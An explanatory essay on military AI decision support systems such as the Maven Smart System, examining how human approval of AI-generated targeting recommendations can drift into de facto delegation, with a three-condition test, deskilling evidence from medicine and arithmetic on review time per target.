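# Military AI decision support and the drift from advice to delegation

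## What are military AI decision support systems, and where are they used?

A military AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and give a human decision-maker assessments, predictions or recommendations, without itself applying force. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, find and rank possible targets, match weapons to those targets and plan logistics. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. Ukraine and Israel have used comparable systems in war, and China has experimented with them. Formally, a person still decides whether to use force, but many scholars of military AI ask whether this is true in practice when the advice comes quickly, in large volumes and without reasons.

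### From written rules to learned patterns

Commanders used computers for advice long before the current wave of AI. Decision support systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that developers wrote by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and a user who doubts the answer can check the formula. The drawback is that someone has to know the rule and be able to write it down.

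Machine learning removes that requirement. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a missile. A learning system contains no written definition of a missile. It compares the object in the sensor data with the objects labelled "missile" in its training data, and its output expresses how well they match. This lets the software handle things for which nobody could write a formula, but its output is probabilistic and depends on whether the training data resemble the battlefield. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed during exercises that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted, and had to work with its developers to improve it.

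"Same input, same output" is only a rough test of the difference, because a trained image classifier that nobody updates will also usually return the same label for the same picture. But the classifier has no rule that a person wrote and another person can read.

Large language models, which are trained on broad collections of text and code, are the newest addition. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, onto classified US networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's language functions. According to the fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analysts can ask questions in plain language, work through documents they upload and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of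 Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can also help develop courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Much of the CSIS account rests on Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the tools are for than of how well they work.

The supplier of Maven's AI models may change. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic went to court over the label. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven.

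Nadibaidze and colleagues sort AI DSS by output into systems that describe (organise and present data), predict, or prescribe a course of action, and note that many products do more than one of these. A descriptive system might identify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one might put the chance that it is an enemy tank at 85 per cent and recommend long-range artillery. The ICRC urges particular caution over prediction and prescription, where the software builds in more assumptions that its user cannot easily see.

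### What AI supplies in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving targets to striking them and assessing the result. AI can contribute at nearly every step. The cycle's pace varies a good deal. For planned air strikes, US doctrine allows 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A separate "dynamic" procedure handles a small number of unforeseen targets.

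The cycle starts with setting objectives. At this stage, software can simulate scenarios and estimate how an adversary might respond. But Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of such uses, and most cases reported as of September 2024 came from lower in the chain of command.

Detection is the best-established use. Computer-vision models scan drone video or satellite images and mark objects that look like vehicles, launchers or ships. An analyst then reviews the marked objects. Other models do similar work on radar, audio, seismic data and intercepted communications.

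The next step is fusion, which joins these separate streams into one picture. This used to be largely clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that his colleagues once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which Ukraine has used, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Wood and colleagues add that users can reportedly set their own triggers for automatic alerts, but caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

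Staff use the fused picture to develop and nominate targets, which means proposing objects or people for attack and assigning each a priority. Software can rank detected objects by the threat they pose, but it may have to infer who people are from how they behave. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly took location and call records from Pakistan's mobile networks and scored individuals on how closely their routines resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. Those scores informed drone strikes, although Nadibaidze and colleagues think they were probably only one part of the process. Israel's Lavender, which also dealt with people, and Gospel are more recent and more disputed examples.

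A nominated target still has to pass a legal check under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, including the choice of targets. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
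- Precautions: those who plan and carry out attacks must take constant care to spare civilians and take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to them.

Software can estimate the blast effects of a bomb or the number of people likely to be in a building. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they may use such estimates to inform that judgement but never to replace it.

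Matching weapons to targets ("weaponeering") depends on what the target is and how much damage the commander wants. Making a building unusable for a few days calls for a different weapon from destroying what is inside it. An aircraft also needs a crew, an escort and fuel from a tanker, and often the best combination is not available for every target. AI DSS can rank the available options, or build several complete courses of action from them that include timing and the expected enemy reaction. For air strikes, this is still partly a proposal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found no overarching AI DSS for the air tasking cycle. They think one could speed up coordination but not replace the judgement of mission planners.

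After the strike, the sensors that found the target can show what is left of it. Analysts compare before-and-after images and record a battle damage assessment, which informs the decision whether to strike again.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven combines most of these steps on one screen. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, and by 2019 it had more than 4 million hours of footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, including the computer-vision models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform soldiers log in to.

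Its inputs include satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Maven's display as a map on which yellow boxes mark possible targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The user can correct or confirm these labels. The user can then select a detection and call up the weapons in the area, and a function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which to use. The options appear side by side with the time to strike, the distance and the fuel needed. The user can order the strike from the same interface and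 watch the result through the sensor feeds.

In the version that the 18th Airborne Corps developed, the software sends the strike request to the chain of command for approval, and it sends target data and fire orders to the artillery only "upon human approval", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. After air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, US Central Command's chief technology officer similarly said that Maven had helped to find potential targets and that people had checked its recommendations. These are descriptions of procedure by those responsible for it, and they do not include how long a check took or how often it led anyone to reject a recommendation.

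A commander can also approve a strike without reviewing everything that led up to it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, announced in March 2026 that by June Maven would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" in its production or dissemination. The first person to examine this intelligence may be the commander who uses it to approve a strike.

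Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). All US combatant commands have the system, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) describes how it has been extended to logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to personnel at every level of the commands covered by its licence (The Vanguard USA, *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*). NATO acquired a version in 2025.

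Several of Ukraine's systems began as volunteer projects. Delta gives commanders a shared live map, GIS Arta passes on enemy locations in real time, and Kropyva sends coordinates from a tablet to the nearest artillery battery. It is uncertain how much GIS Arta and similar tools use AI, and some experts call them traditional software. Even less is publicly known about Russia's systems.

### How they differ from autonomous weapons

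An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. With an AI DSS, by contrast, a person must act on the system's output before force is used. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", meaning that a strike cannot go ahead until a person approves it. A human "on the loop" supervises the process and can stop it.

A single system can both support operators' decisions and act without them. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which the US military fielded in the 1980s, help operators detect and assess what is in the sky, but they can also engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if operators switch that function on. An image-recognition model could likewise be used to draw a box around an object on an analyst's screen or to guide a drone to its target.

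For years diplomats and lawyers concentrated on weapons. The United Nations set up a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomy with weapons in mind. Weapons drew this attention because a machine that kills without anyone's approval poses the moral and legal problem most plainly, whereas decision support seems to leave people in charge. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, warn that this impression is sometimes incorrect. The focus on weapons also left out most of the work of targeting, since by one estimate intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of it, well before anyone fires.

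A human in the loop can also err by relying on the system too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that the user should have followed.

### What the systems promise

The strongest argument for AI DSS is the volume of data. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, and the US military collects far more than Maxar. Without software, no one would see most of this data, including any that might show civilians near a target. But a system can only use the data it receives, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that in the two planning tasks they studied, much of the necessary information was in individual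 units' slides and spreadsheets.

Supporters also expect fewer human errors. Staff get tired, mistype coordinates or work from outdated target lists. The US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A shared database that passes information directly between systems removes some opportunities for such mistakes, but it is unclear how many mistakes it prevents and how many new ones it introduces. CSIS states that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its most striking measure is how few people a targeting cell needed in an exercise, which does not show how good the targets were.

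The third claim is that AI DSS can protect civilians. IHL requires commanders to assess the information available to them from all sources. Software that gathers more of that information in time could help them do so, or help them choose a weapon that does less damage to the surroundings. Palantir now makes civilian protection central to its case, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The ICRC, which has no commercial interest in these systems, accepts that they may have this benefit if armed forces design and use them appropriately, which it says includes giving users time to deliberate and the means to check an output against another source.

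## When does advice become delegation?

The ICRC wants users to have enough time and a second source of information, but formal procedure can hide the fact that one or both are missing. Vice Admiral Whitworth has called Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". Nadibaidze cites the phrase in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* but points out that a human can be present without exercising judgement.

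Whitworth's phrase describes formal authority, the right under rules and procedure to approve or refuse a recommendation. Nadibaidze is concerned with influence, or how much the outcome depends on what that person thinks. An officer who approves every target she receives has full authority but no influence. The same split occurs in de facto delegation, where a human holds formal authority but the system's output determines the outcome in practice. The word "support" can obscure this, and Nadibaidze and colleagues use it with a warning because it implies that the software strengthens the human's role when it may weaken it.

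### Four functions and ten levels of automation

Researchers who study how people work with machines had a vocabulary for this long before the current wave of AI. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work of a human-machine system into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

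- Information acquisition: collecting data, which in targeting includes pointing the sensors and sorting what they pick up.
- Information analysis: combining the data and drawing inferences from them, such as "this vehicle is probably a launcher".
- Decision and action selection: choosing among the options, such as whether to strike and with what.
- Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

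For the choice itself they used a scale of ten levels, which Sheridan had first developed with William Verplank in the 1970s.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
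| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the human |

AI decision support systems are at roughly levels 2 to 5. The 18th Airborne Corps's version of Maven, which sends fire orders to the artillery once a person approves, is at level 5.

But that number describes only one of the four functions. Imagine a system that steers the satellites, discards every image without a vehicle, labels and scores the vehicles that remain, and then shows an officer one target with an "approve" button. Its decision function is still at level 5, and nothing fires without her approval. Acquisition and analysis, however, are almost fully automatic, so any fact that might lead her to refuse has to come through the same software that recommended the target. Whitworth's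 "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence would put a commander in a similar position.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and deal with targets at the same time. In one condition, the computer located and identified each target, and the pilot only released the weapon. Pilots made larger tracking errors when they did everything by hand than with partial or full automation. The automation helped by freeing attention for flying. But tracking error does not measure whether the pilots who only released the weapon also formed their own view of the target.

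Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose a level mainly by its effects on the human operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Their framework shows where a machine has taken over work, but a level-5 system can leave the human with a great deal of influence or almost none.

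### A test for de facto delegation

Three conditions separate a real decision from a formality.

The first is time to consider the particular recommendation. Nadibaidze argues that analysts and operators need time and space to think about a system's effects in the specific context. How much time they get depends on tempo, meaning the speed and volume at which decisions are prepared, made and carried out.

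The person also needs some information about the target from outside the system. Two screens that draw on the same fused data count as one source. Heidy Khlaaf, who has led safety audits of AI systems and is quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, doubts that people who double-check AI output can catch every mistake.

Finally, the person must be free to refuse without penalty. A penalty can be a bad performance report or a smaller burden, such as a form that only refusers have to fill in. An officer with plenty of time and good information may still approve doubtful cases if each refusal counts against her.

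A recommendation has to meet all three conditions. Time to review it and a second source to check it against, for example, are of little use without each other.

There is also a counterfactual question: if the human were removed and every recommendation went through, would the outcomes differ? If not, the human may be a formality. The answer needs care, however, as a small example shows. Suppose a system makes 100 nominations, of which 10 are wrong, and three officers review them:

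- Officer A approves all 100. Removing her would change nothing.
- Officer B refuses 10 at random. On average she stops one wrong nomination and nine sound ones. Removing her would change ten outcomes, but she has exercised no judgement.
- Officer C refuses 8 of the wrong nominations and 2 of the sound ones. She has the same refusal rate as B.

The refusal rate therefore cannot distinguish B from C. A better measure is the share of wrong nominations an officer refuses minus the share of sound ones she refuses. This difference is zero for B and about 78 percentage points for C (80 per cent minus 2.2 per cent). Officer A might also be better than she looks, because a careful reviewer would have approved all 100 nominations if they had all been sound.

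So we have to ask what happens when the system is wrong. Armed forces often do not find out in war which nominations were wrong, but in an exercise they can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport managers test screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed.

### One nomination under two procedures

An invented case shows how the test works. A system nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town as a rocket store, with a probability of 0.87. The system based this estimate on truck movements in satellite images and on a phone, linked to a rocket unit, that has connected to a nearby mast. A targeting officer must approve or refuse the nomination.

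Under one procedure she has forty minutes and can open the original images and phone records. A drone crew that has not seen the nomination flies over the site and reports people unloading sacks. A liaison officer keeps a separate list of food depots from aid agencies, and the warehouse is on it. She refuses the nomination and enters a one-line reason, just as she would for an approval. If the crew had reported rocket crates and the warehouse had not been on the list, she might have approved it, and the procedure would still have passed the test.

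Under the other procedure, the same officer has ninety seconds to decide, and she approves the target. Her screen shows the score, the label "rocket store" and the most suspicious image, which the software selected. A tab marked "corroboration" contains the same trucks and the same phone. She can approve with one click, but refusing opens a form that goes to a senior commander, who also circulates each team's daily total of approved targets.

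Both procedures are at level 5, and both logs record that an authorised officer reviewed the nomination. The second procedure meets none of the three conditions. If officers working under it approve every nomination they receive, it also fails the counterfactual question.

Most real procedures probably fall between these two. A decision that passes the test may still be wrong or unlawful, because an officer with time, independent information and freedom to refuse can misjudge what she sees.

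### How advice drifts into delegation

An armed force can drift from advice to delegation without anyone ordering it, for example when software filters what analysts see. Suppose sensors register 10,000 objects in a day and the software shows an analyst 50 of them. She can reject any of the 50, which protects against false alarms. But she cannot see what the software left out, such as a launcher it overlooked or a school bus that would have changed her view of the vehicles around it.

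Ranking has a subtler effect, because everything on the list remains visible. If there are 40 nominations and enough aircraft for 10 strikes, a busy staff will start at the top. If they refuse two, the nominations ranked 11th and 12th replace them. The staff have changed two of the 10 strikes, but the ranking determined which 12 nominations anyone examined.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst picks a target from a ranked list in which every entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. The target then prepares to move, and the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast and updates the harm estimate. The analyst, a commander and a military lawyer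 can now weigh the extra harm against the risk that the target escapes. Their deliberation may be careful, but all three rely on figures from the same system.

An AI system's output can shape a decision even when it contains no recommendation. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), argues that a system can affect how its users classify a person under IHL without classifying that person itself. The influence is indirect, and users may not notice it.

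Acceptance can also become the default. On the ten-level scale, this is the step from level 5, where the computer waits for approval, to level 6, where it acts unless someone objects in time. A software update can make that change, and so can an office rule. If officers have to justify refusals but not approvals, approving is easier than refusing. A commander might also tell the staff to approve everything that scores above 0.9, which replaces a separate decision about each target with a single decision about the threshold.

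A system's purpose can shift in a similar way. Nadibaidze suggests that Israel's Gospel and Lavender may have been intended as databases for intelligence analysts, but that the military appears to have used them to validate targets.

Finally, advice can become delegation when armed forces lose the people and skills needed to work without the system. They value AI DSS partly because a targeting cell can do the same work with fewer staff. Once those staff have gone, an officer who distrusts a recommendation has nobody to ask for a second analysis. She can still refuse it, but refusing is harder because it leaves her with no target at all.

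### Do people lose the skill to decide?

Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, is often sensible and is one reason to have decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry about a feedback loop in which people hand over more of their reasoning as the systems improve. Deskilling goes further than offloading, because people who have lost the skill cannot take the task back when the tool is switched off.

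Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff school, apply this concern to moral judgement in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. Drawing on Aristotle, they argue that a good commander needs practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and work out what to do about it. Rules cannot supply this ability because they cannot list in advance everything that might matter. People acquire it through practice, just as they become brave by doing brave things, but officers who repeatedly defer to a machine develop a habit of deferring instead. Ringquist and Thompson conclude that AI could erode commanders' judgement even if it made each decision more accurate.

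Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose AI, and they say a commander who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. Their argument also depends on what officers do with the time AI saves them. If software handles routine cases and gives commanders more time for difficult ones, commanders might practise moral judgement more than before. Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements that would settle this, and they decline to assess whether Israeli officers lost moral skill in Gaza.

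The best measured evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

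Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, the rate when they worked without it was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

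The study has important weaknesses. It did not randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The workload did change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The largest drop was at the centre with the highest initial detection rate, as one would expect if that rate had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

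Lost skill may not fully explain the drop in detection. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent from before it was introduced. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is consistent with a change in the patients or the working conditions that lowered detection both with and without AI.

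Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less vigilant rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also doubt that such experienced doctors' skills would change much over a short period, though they say this to rule out other effects of time. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk described the drop as "a genuine change in behavior". Lower vigilance would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as harmful to the patient.

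In targeting, the study is most relevant to analysts who search images while software marks objects for them, because they do a similar task and may sometimes have to do it unaided. A decline in their skill could go unnoticed for longer than a doctor's, since a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, whereas an analyst may never learn whether the people in a building were fighters. However, armed forces control their members' training much more tightly than most employers do, and can schedule regular practice without AI. The study provides very little evidence about moral deskilling, because finding a growth is a matter of perception, while deciding whether expected civilian harm is excessive requires weighing it against the expected military advantage.

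### Have commanders not always relied on staff?

Commanders did not check everything themselves before AI DSS, although critics of these systems sometimes write as though they did. A general who approves a target list relies on analysts he has never met, who rely in turn on informants and sensor operators they may not have met either. If relying on advice one cannot check amounts to delegation, commanders have been delegating for as long as they have had staffs.

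Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, makes a similar point about machines. She traces the shift from the mechanical bombsights of the Second World War, which calculated when to release a bomb, to satellite-guided bombs for which the operator only enters coordinates. She argues that requiring human control has never been standard practice when people hand tasks to tools. Requiring it would sometimes be dangerous. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, the pilot remains responsible for the aircraft but is supposed to keep their hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

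The catapult example works because engineers know what a good launch is and can measure whether they got one. No instrument can measure whether a warehouse is a lawful target. Part of that question is factual, and software may eventually answer that part better than people do. The rest requires someone to judge how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given military advantage.

Human staff also differ from software in ways that matter to a commander. A staff officer can volunteer a doubt, telephone a colleague in another unit, or refuse to put her name to a target. Unlike software, she is answerable under military law. A tired analyst's mistakes affect the targets on one desk, but a flaw in a widely used model can produce the same mistake in every headquarters that runs it.

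These differences are matters of degree. Some staffs punish dissent, and some analysts cannot explain their hunches. The Kunduz hospital strike happened with a large human staff in place. A commander who signs his staff's target list unread fails the three-condition test just as clearly as one who clicks through a computer's recommendations. The objection therefore shows that de facto delegation is older than AI. But when a commander delegates to a staff, someone has normally judged the target, whereas possibly no one has when he delegates to software whose output nobody examines.

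Kahn thinks that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, and that testing, training and doctrine matter more, but she does not conclude that human judgement is unnecessary. Most critics of AI DSS would agree with much of this. Kahn is more optimistic than they are, though. She thinks that armed forces could become better than companies at managing these risks, because they have so much control over the people who use their systems.

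### Could AI make human judgement more important?

Some scholars, including Herwin Meerveld and his co-authors in *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), think it is irresponsible for armed forces to refuse AI. They reason that failing to use a tool can also harm people. If a commander does without software that would have revealed a family in a building, the commander may kill them.

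Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, described such a case in a statement to the US Senate. In a drill, a small drone flew itself through a building and sent video to a commander outside. Within minutes the team knew which rooms were empty, where family members were sleeping and where the target was. Flournoy had advised the company that made the drone, and a successful drill is weak evidence about combat. But in this example AI automates acquisition, one of the four functions, and leaves the decision to people. An argument for using AI to look into a building does not by itself support using it to rank the people inside.

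Meerveld has also argued that responsible use depends heavily on circumstances. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) combines five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of operation and three phases of conflict into 75 contexts. An underwater vehicle may have to react to a mine at once, whereas satellite operators often have hours or days to avoid a collision and can review the software's reasoning in detail. The test for delegation has to allow for these differences, because forty minutes would be ample time for a decision about a warehouse but far too long for one about an incoming missile.

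Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, go further and argue that AI makes people more important in war. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, and by their economic reasoning this makes the things used alongside it, good data and clear judgement, more valuable. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, define judgement as working out the payoffs, meaning how good or bad each possible result would be.

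A simple formula shows why prediction alone cannot settle the matter. Let *p* be the probability that the warehouse is a rocket store, *G* the gain from destroying one and *H* the harm from destroying a food depot by mistake. A commander who only compared expected gain with expected harm would strike if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *H* / (*G* + *H*). If the harm is four times the gain, the threshold is 0.8, and the system's 0.87 is high enough. If it is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9, and the commander should refuse. Better software can improve *p*, but someone still has to decide on *G* and *H*. (The law is stricter than this formula, since it prohibits some attacks however large the gain.)

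That someone need not be the officer who approves the strike. A developer or a headquarters may have set the threshold months earlier, using judgement that shaped the outcome but without considering this warehouse. Greipl sees the human role as spread over a system's whole life, from the choice to invest in it to the review after its use. On that view, looking only at the final approval misses much of what people contribute. This is a fair criticism of the three-condition test, but whoever sets a threshold in advance cannot take account of a drone crew's later report about sacks of flour. Earlier decisions can therefore supplement the final one but cannot fully replace it.

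Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim is also about how valuable judgement is, not how much of it armed forces will exercise. Judgement can become more important while the people meant to supply it lose influence. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves warn that good data and clear judgement may be lacking in war. They expect that adopting AI will make armed forces more complex organisations, and that adversaries will attack both the data and the judgement on which the systems depend.

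## Does a faster tempo leave time to judge?

Human judgement takes time, and armed forces buy AI DSS largely to save time. When software shortens the work of preparing a target, a headquarters can use the saved time to examine each target more closely, process more targets, or do the same work with fewer people.

### Why armed forces want speed

A mobile rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a headquarters that needs an hour to approve a strike will hit the site after the launcher has left. Speed can also protect a force, because the side that strikes first may destroy weapons the enemy would have used against it. A Carnegie Endowment conversation about Project Maven traces the programme to Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who wanted processes so fast that the United States could get ahead of an adversary's thinking. Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the war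 in Iran to argue that military advantage increasingly depends on processing information and shortening decision cycles.

Competition makes it hard for one side to slow down. Suppose two armies each give their officers ten minutes per target. If one army cuts this to five, it will catch more launchers before they move, so the other has a reason to cut its time too. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage over the other and both make more mistakes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had. An agreement to slow down would be hard to verify, since neither army can see how long the other's officers look at a screen.

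The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, used similar reasoning in an AI strategy memo in January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and lets a new board waive testing requirements that act as "blockers". This concerns how quickly to field AI, not how long an officer spends on a target, but less testing probably means more errors for the officer to catch. The same article reports that China has sought AI decision support through its military procurement, and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day in Ukraine with unmanned systems.

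The dilemma is sharpest for launchers and incoming missiles. A bridge will usually still be there in an hour, and an army gains nothing by hitting the wrong building quickly. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates two causes of time pressure. Scarcity of time is "inherent" when the situation sets the deadline, as an incoming missile does. It is "induced" when an officer's superiors set the deadline by expecting people to keep up with the software. The paper's example of induced scarcity is Gaza, where one Israeli source reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target. Competition with an enemy explains inherent scarcity much better than it explains a quota set by superiors.

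### What the output figures measure

The best-known productivity figure for Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which a cell of about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS states that the software has improved dramatically since then. However, people in an exercise do not face the same confusion or consequences as people in a war.

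A second figure, 1,000 an hour, began as an ambition. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco's 2024 study, which described helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal". In May 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth still called it a "new vision" of Army leaders, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). By March 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, had reported Whitworth as saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army may have reached its goal in those ten months, or someone may have misreported the goal as an achievement.

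The two versions also refer to different things. Whitworth's 2025 remark was about "high-quality decisions" that included dismissing targets, so a dismissal would count towards the thousand. The 2026 version refers to recommendations, which software can produce whether or not anyone reads them.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before large language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites a fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but attributes it to an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two accounts probably rest on the same source. "Processing" a target could also mean anything from flagging a vehicle in an image to completing a legal check.

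In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reported Whitworth's remarks on "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence products that his agency already circulated, so the June 2026 start date given by Tom's Hardware is doubtful. Each product had a label showing which steps a machine had performed, so that commanders could ask further questions. Whitworth added that in targeting, a person may still need to double-check the model.

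A separate launch in June 2026 remains unconfirmed. MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports that Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the agency's associate director for operations, described a more conventional routine at a conference that month. He said computer vision helps analysts choose which images to look at, and the analysts then interpret them.

### How many minutes does each target get?

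To see what these rates would mean for the people who approve targets, suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift every day. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day (20 × 12 × 60), and dividing those minutes by the number of targets gives the average time for each. The last column shows how many reviewers the headquarters would need to give every target forty minutes, the time the officer in the warehouse example had under the better procedure.

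| Targets to review | Average time with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 minutes | 56 |
| 5,000 a day | 2.9 minutes | 278 |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 36 seconds | about 1,330 |

At the highest rate, careful review would need a staff nearly as large as the 2003 cell. But few headquarters would sustain that rate for a whole day. If it lasted one hour and all 20 reviewers were working, each target would get 72 seconds of review.

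The calculation also treats every target as new. Planners vet many targets long before a war, and had probably vetted some of the more than 1,000 that US forces struck in the first 24 hours in Iran. A target vetted in advance needs less attention on the day of the strike, although someone still has to check that the building's use has not changed.

Averages also hide differences between cases. At 5,000 targets a day, the reviewers could spend one minute on each of 4,500 simple cases and still have almost 20 minutes for each of the other 500. This might be sensible, but it depends on who sorts the cases. If the software sorts them and puts a food depot among the simple ones, the reviewers would spend only one minute on the depot.

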